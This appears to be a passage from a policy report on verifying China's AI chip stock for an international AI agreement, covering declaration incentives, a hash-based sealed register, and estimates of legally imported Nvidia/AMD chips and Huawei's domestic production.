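China has started to measure its computing capacity for economic reasons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, complained in January 2026 that users could not find, schedule or make good use of computing power spread across regions and owners. That month, CCTV News reported that the industry ministry had ordered automated monitoring of computing resources in all 31 mainland provinces, regions and municipalities and at major computing companies by the end of 2026. The ministry's notice also calls for checks on the quality of the data.

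Some local rules go further. Shanghai's data bureau requires suppliers that join the city's monitoring and scheduling platform to report the type and scale of their computing resources. A national scheme, which Shanghai's economic commission is helping to extend, assigns computing resources unique identifier codes so that they can enter a common market. These codes seem to identify resources on offer rather than individual chips, and a company that wanted to hide chips would not join the market.

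Energy inspectors visit data centres too. Shanghai's inspection notice for 2026, 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), includes computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks. Chinese statistics usually count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is about 2 megawatts, enough for perhaps 1,500 H100s. These inspections could help find medium-sized clusters, but not ones near 16 H100e.

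All this would give Beijing a head start with large commercial sites. But the systems are built to measure capacity, and an inspector cannot tell from a total in petaflops which chips to look for. Officials also publish the national total as capacity (1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026)).

Existing penalties for misreporting are also too weak. The Statistics Law, which Beijing's statistics bureau quotes in its rules for surveys of the digital economy, requires organisations to report truthfully and completely. Those that do not can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or 500,000 yuan in serious cases, and self-employed traders can be fined up to 10,000 yuan. Even the largest fine is less than a tenth of the October 2026 price of one eight-chip H200 server.

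### Reasons to declare too little or too much

The simplest reason to under-declare is to keep a reserve. If the agreement collapsed, or if the other side cheated, undeclared chips would give China a head start. This incentive is strongest under a strict agreement, because a small reserve gives the largest advantage when nobody else is allowed to train large models.

Military use of AI chips could also make China reluctant to declare them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state may believe that the openness needed to show compliance will make it less safe. Even a bare count of chips at a military site could reveal how much the armed forces rely on AI.

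A complete register would also contain evidence against the people who supplied the smuggled chips. American prosecutors can charge those who broke export law, and a serial number may identify a particular distributor. A Chinese company that named its supplier would endanger that supplier and lose a source of chips. The company might also fear its own government, because Beijing has restricted imports of the H20 and H200.

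Owners may also worry about confiscation. Scher and colleagues do not require governments to take ownership of chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. But clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move into monitored facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. A small company might see little difference between this and losing its chips.

Finally, a register with coordinates could serve as a list of targets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a similar danger did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and that deterrence and shielding could reduce the risk. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because both countries also had missile submarines whose positions they kept secret, while a data centre cannot move. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues explicitly permits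 sabotage or military strikes against AI hardware as a last resort if a state is violating the agreement, and its notes list making chips easier to disable as an advantage of gathering them in fewer places.

A register would reveal little about the largest sites, however. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably already locate data centres as small as around 10,000 H100e, so China would mainly be disclosing the locations of smaller and military sites.

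China and its companies also have good reasons to declare fully. Hidden chips are awkward to use because they need electricity, staff and spare parts, and their owner cannot openly sell access to them. Declared chips could run legally and might qualify for repairs by Nvidia. A state caught hiding one site will also struggle to convince others that the rest of its declaration is honest, as Iraq did in the 1990s. Disclosing a chip is least risky in the opening declaration, because one that appears later will look like a violation.

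Some agreements would give China a reason to overstate its chip stock. If each side could expand by 10% of its baseline a year, overstating the baseline by 300,000 H100e would let China add an extra 30,000 H100e every year. Payments for surrendered chips would similarly give owners a reason to report chips that do not exist or that they have not yet bought.

### What Chinese officials have said

Chinese officials have supported cooperation on AI risks, but their statements do not commit them to counting chips. In September 2026, the foreign ministry said Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. At their next meeting, on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according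 to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which also reports that the foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new American rule on remote access to chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". He was talking about relations in general, but a demand that only China open its data centres would plainly not fit that description.

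The rest is inference. The Straits Times reported that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, speaking to the press before the November meeting, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Lee and Hedlin expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new American chip restrictions as a test of the improved relations. The motives for hiding chips described above are inferences too, drawn from China's situation and the history of arms control. No Chinese official appears to have said that Beijing would withhold a declaration for fear of prosecutions or air strikes.

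### Making honesty cheaper

An owner's choice can be written as a rough inequality. Suppose that an owner who is caught loses the chips and pays a fine. Declaring is then the better choice if

value when declared > (1 − p) × value when hidden − p × fine

where p is the chance of discovery. Take an H200 server worth 6 million yuan when hidden and, because monitoring limits its use, 4 million when declared. With a fine of 500,000 yuan, the owner should declare if the chance of discovery is above 31%. If the government adds 1.5 million yuan in compensation, the figure falls to 8%. The values are invented, but they show that compensation can partly make up for weak policing.

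Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could compensate owners by buying their chips outright, or by letting them keep the chips in monitored facilities with benefits such as subsidised electricity. The draft's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100s comes to about $31,000 a chip, but H200 servers in mainland China cost more than $110,000 a chip in October 2026. Few owners in China would sell at the lower price, and an offer based on the higher price could draw in newly smuggled chips unless it covered only chips already in the country on the baseline date.

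Money does not help a supplier who fears prison, so an amnesty for past purchases would be needed as well. It would have to apply under both governments' laws and protect foreign middlemen as well as Chinese buyers. It should cover only purchases made before its announcement, because a later cutoff would reward a last round of smuggling. American politicians may dislike forgiving smugglers. Chinese companies have seen American chip policy reverse several times and might not trust a promise that the next administration could withdraw. A more modest version would let owners leave the supplier's name blank. This would keep the register from identifying the supplier, but it would also remove the most useful cross-check.

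Confidentiality should be easier to offer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes declarations of who owns chips from declarations of how they use them, which could include AI models and training data and are much more sensitive. A baseline needs only declarations of ownership. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for keeping such information private. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement, and the International Atomic Energy Agency forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets. But a declaration kept from the public could still serve as a target list, because the other government would have it and is the one that might attack.

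Equal duties on the United States would make a declaration easier for Beijing to accept and would give it an account of the larger American stock in return. They would also burden Washington. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report even safety incidents to the government, so a compulsory chip register would probably need new legislation. American intelligence agencies would have reasons to keep sites off the list. Chinese companies would still risk more by declaring, because American companies could mostly declare chips that they bought legally.

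Declaring clusters in stages, from largest to smallest, would let the parties start with those they can find quickly. In their appendix, Scher and colleagues aim to have clusters above 10,000 H100e under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. China reportedly had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 chips at the end of 2025 (GMT8 Press, *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second*, 2026). Many of these may fall below the first-day threshold, since 10,000 H20s are only about 1,500 H100e.

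This timetable conflicts with Article V, which requires a register of every cluster above 16 H100e within 120 days. If the appendix's time estimate is right, the first Chinese register would be incomplete even if everyone reported honestly. The parties would need a period in which a government can add small clusters without penalty, though a government about to be caught hiding a cluster could use that period to escape punishment. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a staged process gives states more opportunity to hide chips. An early ban on unreported chip movements would help, as would locking the register's contents before anyone opens it.

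### Sealing the register

Cryptographic escrow can do this. China would commit itself to a complete register on the baseline date but reveal the entries only as inspectors needed them. It relies on a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the file, or find a second file with the same fingerprint. The procedure would be:

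1. China writes each entry in an agreed format and adds a long random number to it. Without that number, American analysts could guess an entry, compute its fingerprint and see whether it matched.
2. China computes a fingerprint for every entry and gives the full list of fingerprints to the other side. It also openly declares its total for each model of chip, so that others can compare the totals with trade and production data.
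3. The inspectors select fingerprints at random, and China hands over the matching entries with their random numbers.
4. The inspectors recompute the fingerprints. If they match, the entries have not changed since the baseline date, and the inspectors visit the sites to see whether they are true.

China would therefore not have to disclose all its locations at once. Random selection also means that few entries need to be opened. If 5% of the entries were false, opening 60 at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one false entry (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

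China could still cheat by sealing two versions of an entry, one with 500 chips and one with 5,000, and opening whichever suited the visit. The rules could prevent this by requiring China to list the entries in order of location and to open the neighbours of each selected entry, which would reveal any second version.

Escrow does not prevent omission. In the earlier example, a state declares 1,000 chips at one site and leaves out 200 in another province. It seals a single entry, opens it on request, and the fingerprint matches. Inspectors could open every entry in the register and never learn of the 200 chips, because no entry lists them. If an informant later led inspectors to the second site, the state could not claim that the site had been in the register from the start, because it would have no entry for that location to open.

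## Estimating legal imports and purchases made ahead of export controls

Sellers keep their own records, so an independent estimate can start with the chips that foreign companies sold to China legally, even if a declaration omits some of them. ChinaTalk estimates these sales at about 460,000 H100e (90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000), or roughly a quarter of the computing power inside the country. Nearly all of the legally sold computing power came from Nvidia, and a little came from its American competitor AMD.

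### From revenue to chips

Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips of each model it sells, but as a listed company it has to publish its revenue. Epoch AI works from revenue to chips in three steps. It takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data-centre computing products, which leaves out gaming, cars and networking equipment. It divides this among chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. Then it divides each model's revenue by an average price drawn from press and analyst reports:

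chips = computing revenue × the model's share ÷ average price

The H20 calculation covers two periods. From February 2024 to January 2025, the H20 brought in about 13% of Nvidia's $102.3 billion computing revenue, or $13.3 billion. At $12,200 per chip, that is 1.09 million H20s. In the following quarter, Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion of H20s, or 400,000 chips at $11,400 each. The total of 1.49 million matches ChinaTalk's figure because ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's data. At 0.15 H100e per chip, the 1.49 million chips equal about 223,000 H100e.

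The prices are the weakest numbers here. Epoch AI allows a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025, and the result moves a good deal between the two ends:

| Average price in 2024 and in 2025 | H20s sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 and $13,000 | 1.24 million | 186,000 |
| $12,200 and $11,400 | 1.49 million | 223,000 |
| $10,000 and $10,000 | 1.79 million | 268,000 |

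An error in the H20's share of revenue matters less. One percentage point either way changes the 2024 count by about 84,000 chips, or 12,500 H100e.

Epoch AI has had one chance to test its whole method against figures from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said that the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.5 million, so it was about 8% too high for the H100s and H200s and 15% too low for the Blackwell chips.

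### Servers, billing addresses and customs codes

Estimating chip sales from revenue gives too high a count if some of the revenue came from complete servers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that an eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than its chips alone. If Nvidia had sold every H20 in 2024 as part of a server at the same premium, $13.3 billion in revenue would correspond to 790,000 chips instead of 1.09 million. The real error is probably much smaller, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most servers and buy only the chips from Nvidia.

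Nvidia's revenue by region is hard to interpret because the billing address can differ from the country where the chips end up. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia often reaches its final customers through server makers and distributors. A Taiwanese assembler might pay for chips that end up in Guizhou, or a Chinese company might pay through a Singapore subsidiary for servers that go to Malaysia.

Regional revenue also includes products that are not AI chips. Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told CNBC in November 2026 that about 10% of the company's shipments go to China, for gaming, cars and workstations. That figure is probably not a share of revenue, because Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, and 10% of that is more than everything it earned outside its data-centre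 division.

Customs data record where goods physically go rather than where the buyer is billed. But tariff codes group AI servers with other computers, so an analyst has to guess from the declared value which shipments contain AI chips. Re-exports can also cause double counting, since a server shipped from Taiwan to Shenzhen through Hong Kong can appear as an import into both Hong Kong and the mainland. Customs data are therefore more useful for checking the timing and size of known sales than for counting chips.

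This problem is much smaller for the chips that Nvidia designed for China. Almost all H20s, A800s and H800s were meant for Chinese customers, so an estimator can mostly ignore the billing address, though some of these chips may have gone to data centres that Chinese companies run abroad.

### The legal stock by model

ChinaTalk gives a range only for the total. The ranges for Nvidia's models in the table below come from recalculating ChinaTalk's figures with the low and high ends of Epoch AI's price ranges, holding everything else fixed.

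| Model | Legal sale window | Units | H100e | Range in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | June 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 51,000 to 76,000 |
| AMD MI250X | until October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 | none given |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 31,000 to 47,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 98,000 to 138,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 186,000 to 268,000 |
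| AMD MI308X | about the same as the H20 | 32,500 | 21,500 | none given |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 (ChinaTalk) |

The A100's range is too narrow. Nvidia sold the A100 all over the world, so an estimator has to guess how many went to China as well as what they cost, and ChinaTalk attributes most of the uncertainty in its total to this model. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022, so if ChinaTalk's A100 figure comes from them, it omits chips that China bought in 2020 and 2021. Many of those may no longer work, since Epoch AI assumes that chips typically last three to six years.

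The MI308X figure looks too high. It implies 0.66 H100e per chip, but the October 2023 rule generally required a licence for chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, which is 0.30 H100e. If the MI308X stayed under this limit, its total would be at most 10,000 H100e. This correction removes about 2.5% from the legal stock, well within ChinaTalk's range.

Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives intervals for single quarters. For the first quarter of 2023, it estimates 29,250 A800s, with a range of about 22,400 to 38,100.

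The market research firm IDC gives a far higher count than the figures above, estimating that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards in China and AMD 160,000, apparently in 2025 alone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. At the price of an H20, 2.2 million cards would have cost about $25 billion. But Nvidia's H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025, and its data-centre chip sales to China were essentially nil in the quarter to October, as Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) reported. Most of IDC's cards were therefore probably cheaper models, or reached China without passing through Nvidia's China sales. Using the IDC figure requires knowing which models it includes.

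### Orders that ran ahead of the rules

Chinese companies have ordered chips early at least twice because they expected a ban. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024. Before the second batch was due, the US rule of October 2023 barred Nvidia from shipping those models without a licence. Counting the $4 billion as delivered would add roughly 130,000 H100e to the estimate of China's stock, more than a quarter of ChinaTalk's total for legal purchases.

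Chinese companies placed larger orders in early 2025. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wrote that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips, when China had roughly a million. The licence requirement of April 2025 cut deliveries short. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that spring, less than 30% of the value of those orders, and some of the chips sold may have belonged to earlier orders.

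Deliveries rose less sharply than orders. H20 sales in that last quarter were about 38% above the previous year's quarterly average, but Nvidia's other sales were growing too, and the H20's share of computing revenue stayed near 13%. IFP argues that manufacturing capacity limited Nvidia's output and that each chip had several willing buyers. If so, a rush of orders mostly lengthens the queue, and estimates based on press reports of orders will overstate how many chips a country stockpiled.

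Sales data also cannot show what a buyer did with the chips. A company that receives 100,000 H20s in March might install all of them by June to meet growing demand for its AI services, or store half in case of a ban. Nvidia's revenue would be the same in both cases. The report that Chinese companies had accumulated about a year's supply of H20s suggests they were storing chips, but IFP infers from Tencent's publications that the company probably used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model.

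To measure storage, inspectors would have to compare deliveries with installations:

chips in storage = chips delivered − chips installed − chips resold, returned or scrapped

The seller can supply only the first term, and the others require the buyer's asset records and an inspection of its warehouses. Huawei's stockpile of foreign dies and memory needs to be calculated separately because sales figures for finished chips don't include those parts.

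### What happened to the H200 in 2026

ChinaTalk's total leaves out the H200, which was not legally sold to China until 2026. An H200 counts as about one H100e, so even modest deliveries matter.

By May, the United States had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also describes a growing list of licensed buyers but negligible deliveries.

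Beijing then let some chips in. Chinese officials told several companies they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, according to a July report in The Information cited in Reuters' November story on the chips waiting in Hong Kong. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. American licences apparently allowed each company up to 100,000, but James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) says most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says they had to stay in Hong Kong, and that Hong Kong cannot supply the power to run them.

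These delivery figures come from unnamed sources. The best figure from a named company is Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products (the H100 generation) to China in the quarter to 25 October. Kress announced it on an earnings call and said Nvidia had no current plans for further shipments, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices for the H100 and H200, $22,000 to $30,000 per chip, that sum would buy 80,000 to 109,000 chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cautions that Nvidia did not say how much of the sum came from H200s. Chips sold to a Chinese customer also may not have entered the mainland.

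The reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with the licensed sales that Nvidia announced. At $25,600 each, the chips would be worth about $15 billion, more than six times those sales. Nvidia or its distributors may still own many of them, Nvidia may have booked sales to buyers elsewhere, or the sources may have the number wrong. Warehouse receipts and proof of ownership would settle the question. Until then, a careful estimate for the mainland would include the 20,000 chips reported for ByteDance and Tencent and allow for tens of thousands more. The sources in Reuters' November story mention several companies with about 10,000 each, as well as small shipments through intermediaries.

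Forecasts and orders would have been poor guides to actual sales, which can be much higher or lower. In August, Nvidia assumed it would earn no revenue from data-centre computing in China that quarter, but it sold $2.4 billion. In October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that American rules still allow, for over $35 billion. One source in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* expected Nvidia to fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million, about twice what Nvidia could reportedly make worldwide in 2027. Commercial deliveries are due to begin in the first quarter of 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026), so a baseline set in 2026 should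 include none of these cards except any early samples.

### Which records to request

Outside estimators have to infer from revenue what Nvidia and AMD can look up. The two companies' shipping records would replace the guesses about price and product share with actual counts, so inspectors should ask for these first. The most useful records would be:

- Nvidia's and AMD's shipments by model, with serial numbers, dates, and both the billing and the delivery address. Returns and cancelled orders should be included.
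- Server makers' and distributors' sales, matched to the serial numbers of the chips inside each server. Without these, the trail of most chips ends at the assembler.
- For H200s, the licence files, the results of the independent testing in the United States that each licence requires, and the payments of the 25% American tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to China.
- Hong Kong warehouse and re-export records, along with China's import permits.
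- The buyers' invoices and asset registers, which show whether chips went into servers, into storage or to another company.

Records of A100 sales from 2020 and 2021 deserve early attention because they are the oldest and would fill the largest gap in the public estimate.

Legal purchases are the best-documented part of China's stock because very few companies sold the chips, those companies publish audited accounts, and neither buyers nor sellers had a reason to hide lawful sales. The upper bound of ChinaTalk's interval is 1.4 times the lower bound for legal purchases, compared with about seven times for smuggled chips. Even so, the interval for legal purchases spans 175,000 H100e, 13 times the significant quantity of 13,000 H100e calculated earlier for a training limit of 10²⁶ operations. Shipping records could remove most of the uncertainty about how many chips China bought. They are much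 weaker evidence of where the chips are now, since an A100 may have been resold several times since 2021.

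## Estimating domestic production from wafers, dies and memory

Foreign sellers have no records of the chips that Chinese companies design themselves, so estimators calculate production from the wafers, dies and memory that go into them. ChinaTalk estimates that all Chinese-made AI chips total about 904,000 H100e (90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million). That is half of the computing power in China, and Huawei supplied more than three quarters of that half.

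### From wafers and memory to finished chips

Because a chip needs both logic dies and memory, the calculation has two ceilings:

logic ceiling = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

memory ceiling = memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip

finished chips = the lower ceiling × packaging yield

Yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work.

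The two logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C measure about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. A standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 80 of them. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) cites an estimate by the securities firm Mizuho that the yield is around 30%, which leaves 24 working dies per wafer, enough for 12 chips. Each 910C also needs 128 gigabytes of memory, or eight of the 16-gigabyte foreign stacks that Huawei stockpiled. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80%.

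The number of wafers is much less certain. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, would reach 45,000 wafers a month on its most advanced lines by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a plan to expand such lines five-fold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000.

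Suppose that Huawei gets 10,000 wafers a month for the 910C. For memory, take the 2 million stacks that Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce in 2026:

logic ceiling = 120,000 × 80 × 0.30 ÷ 2 = 1.44 million chips

memory ceiling = 2 million ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips

finished chips = 250,000 × 0.80 = 200,000

Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change | Logic ceiling | Memory ceiling | Finished 910Cs |
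|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,440,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| 20,000 wafers a month | 2,880,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Die yield of 15% | 720,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Packaging yield of 60% | 1,440,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| 4 million memory stacks | 1,440,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 |
| 15 million memory stacks | 1,440,000 | 1,875,000 | 1,152,000 |

While memory is scarce, doubling the wafers or halving the yield changes how many dies are left over but not how many chips are finished. In the unchanged case, Huawei would accumulate about 2.4 million working dies a year that it had no memory for. Logic dies limit production only in the last row, which adds a stockpile of 13 million foreign memory stacks.

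Yield also depends heavily on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies will work on the same process. This probably explains why Huawei gave its newer Ascend 950 two dies of about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate implied by Mizuho's 30%, roughly half of these smaller dies would work, and each wafer would supply about 35 chips instead of 12. An inspector who knew how many wafers SMIC had processed, but not which die was on them, could therefore misjudge the number of chips by a factor of nearly three.

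### Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would make 1.5 million in 2026, with the 2026 chips providing 880,000 H100e of computing power. If that is right, Huawei's 2026 chips have more computing power than all the chips it made in the previous two years. Epoch AI built the 2026 figure from separate sources of memory. The H100e figures in each row below come from the chips' rated speeds.

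| Model | Memory | Chips | H100e | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 | Press report of Huawei's plan |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left in the stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 | Estimated purchases minus estimated use |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 | Analysts' wafer figures, assumed shares and delays |
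| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | Two distributors' revenue, assumed price |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 | |

Epoch AI estimates 530,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. For 2026, its central estimate is that Huawei's output will be just under 4% of Nvidia's, rising to 6% at the extremes of its intervals. If Nvidia makes 23 million H100e as expected, Huawei would make about 1.4 million at 6%.

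The total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But the two figures aren't fully independent, since half of Epoch AI's count is also based on a report of Huawei's plans.

The estimate for Chinese HBM depends on several assumptions. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise the wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory, that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT, and that five months pass between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Treating 30,000 wafers as a year-end rate and including the five-month delay reduce the estimate by a factor of four, from nearly a million chips to 240,000.

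Even the estimate of 240,000 chips in this row may be too high. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, no Chinese company could make HBM in volume as of November. Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's newest HBM reportedly worked, compared with about 70% at the Korean maker SK hynix, and nobody had confirmed any production at XMC. If none of the chips in this row were finished in 2026, the total would fall to about 1.26 million chips and 760,000 H100e.

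Sources also disagree about the memory in the 950PR. Tom's Hardware says a Huawei card built on this chip has 112 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI infers from the low memory speed and a purported photograph that the memory is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper type common in phones. If it were ordinary HBM, 750,000 chips would need 84 million gigabytes, nearly twice what Epoch AI thinks Huawei had left in its stockpile at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's explanation is more plausible, and Huawei may be calling its own design HBM.

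Revenue offers a rough check. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, based on orders it had already received. The research firm TrendForce relays early-2026 prices of around 60,000 yuan for a 950PR card and 90,000 yuan for a 910C. At those prices, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's model would bring in about $12.5 billion. This supports those two rows, but leaves no revenue for the 320,000 950DTs. The orders may not have included them, because Huawei planned to release that chip only in the fourth quarter. Large customers probably also pay less than the quoted prices.

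### Dies and memory from before the controls

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers in 2024 through a shell company called Sophgo.

Nobody outside Huawei seems to know how many of the TSMC dies remain, but the production estimates allow a rough calculation. The chips that SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei made in 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei used about 2.5 million. The TSMC dies alone could have covered this and left 400,000, but SMIC was also making dies then. Every SMIC die that went into a chip would have left another TSMC die in storage. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up the TSMC dies by mid-2026. This is possible, since the 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 1.1 million dies in 2026, but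 some of those could also come from SMIC.

Huawei's suppliers rushed to buy the foreign memory. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in that month. They put the total from all suppliers at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

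Epoch AI estimates how much stockpiled memory was left at the start of 2026 by subtraction. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's chips from late 2024 and 2025 contained 97 million gigabytes, so it used about 122 million including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 finished 910Cs. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile during 2025, leaving enough for another 150,000 chips and bringing the total in its model to 430,000.

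A small error in either assumption greatly changes a remainder like this. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder falls from 280,000 to 150,000, and at 90% it rises to 410,000. Changing the packaging yield by ten percentage points has the same effect.

An inventory on 1 January 2026 would have missed all of this memory without the parts schedule suggested earlier. At Epoch AI's central estimate, Huawei could turn it into about 340,000 H100e within a year, nearly a fifth of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile during 2026, but an inspector should not rely on this, because Patel and colleagues had expected foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025.

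China has also continued to receive new foreign memory. Patel and colleagues say two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, presumably so that buyers could remove it. They believe this route closed after they exposed it. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026) cites a Reuters source as saying that Chinese companies were still getting HBM through grey-market channels in 2026.

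To estimate the amount, Epoch AI treats unusually high revenue at the two distributors as income from smuggled memory and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. The extra revenue could have come from legal products, and it excludes sales by other smugglers. Memory prices have also risen sharply, and at $30 per gigabyte the same revenue would equal enough memory for 40,000 chips in 2026 instead of 80,000.

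### The other Chinese designers

Nine other companies have together sold nearly as many chips as Huawei, but those chips have less than a third of the combined computing power of Huawei's. ChinaTalk compiled the following figures in April 2026 and says such numbers can come directly from company reports.

| Designer | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
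| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | 0.19 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 0.18 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | 0.15 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 0.24 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | 0.19 |
| Total | 1,195,000 | 204,000 | 0.17 |

The figures for Iluvatar, Moore Threads and Enflame stop around June 2025, so they are too low for a baseline set in late 2026. At least two smaller companies, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, have each shipped 10,000 chips or more but publish no specifications. Prospectuses should improve these counts, since a company going public has to explain its revenue.

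Epoch AI estimates sales of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, from the company's 2025 annual report. The report gives 117,436 units sold across all products, including small chips for devices outside data centres. Epoch AI divides the revenue from these small chips by an estimated price of 471 yuan, which gives about 7,200 units. Subtracting them leaves roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Adding 25,000 from 2024 brings the total to 135,000, which is 35,000 fewer than in ChinaTalk's table. ChinaTalk may have included older models or sales from early 2026.

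The report also shows that Cambricon produced about 10,000 more units in 2025 than it sold. An inventory based only on sales would miss any units the company still held.

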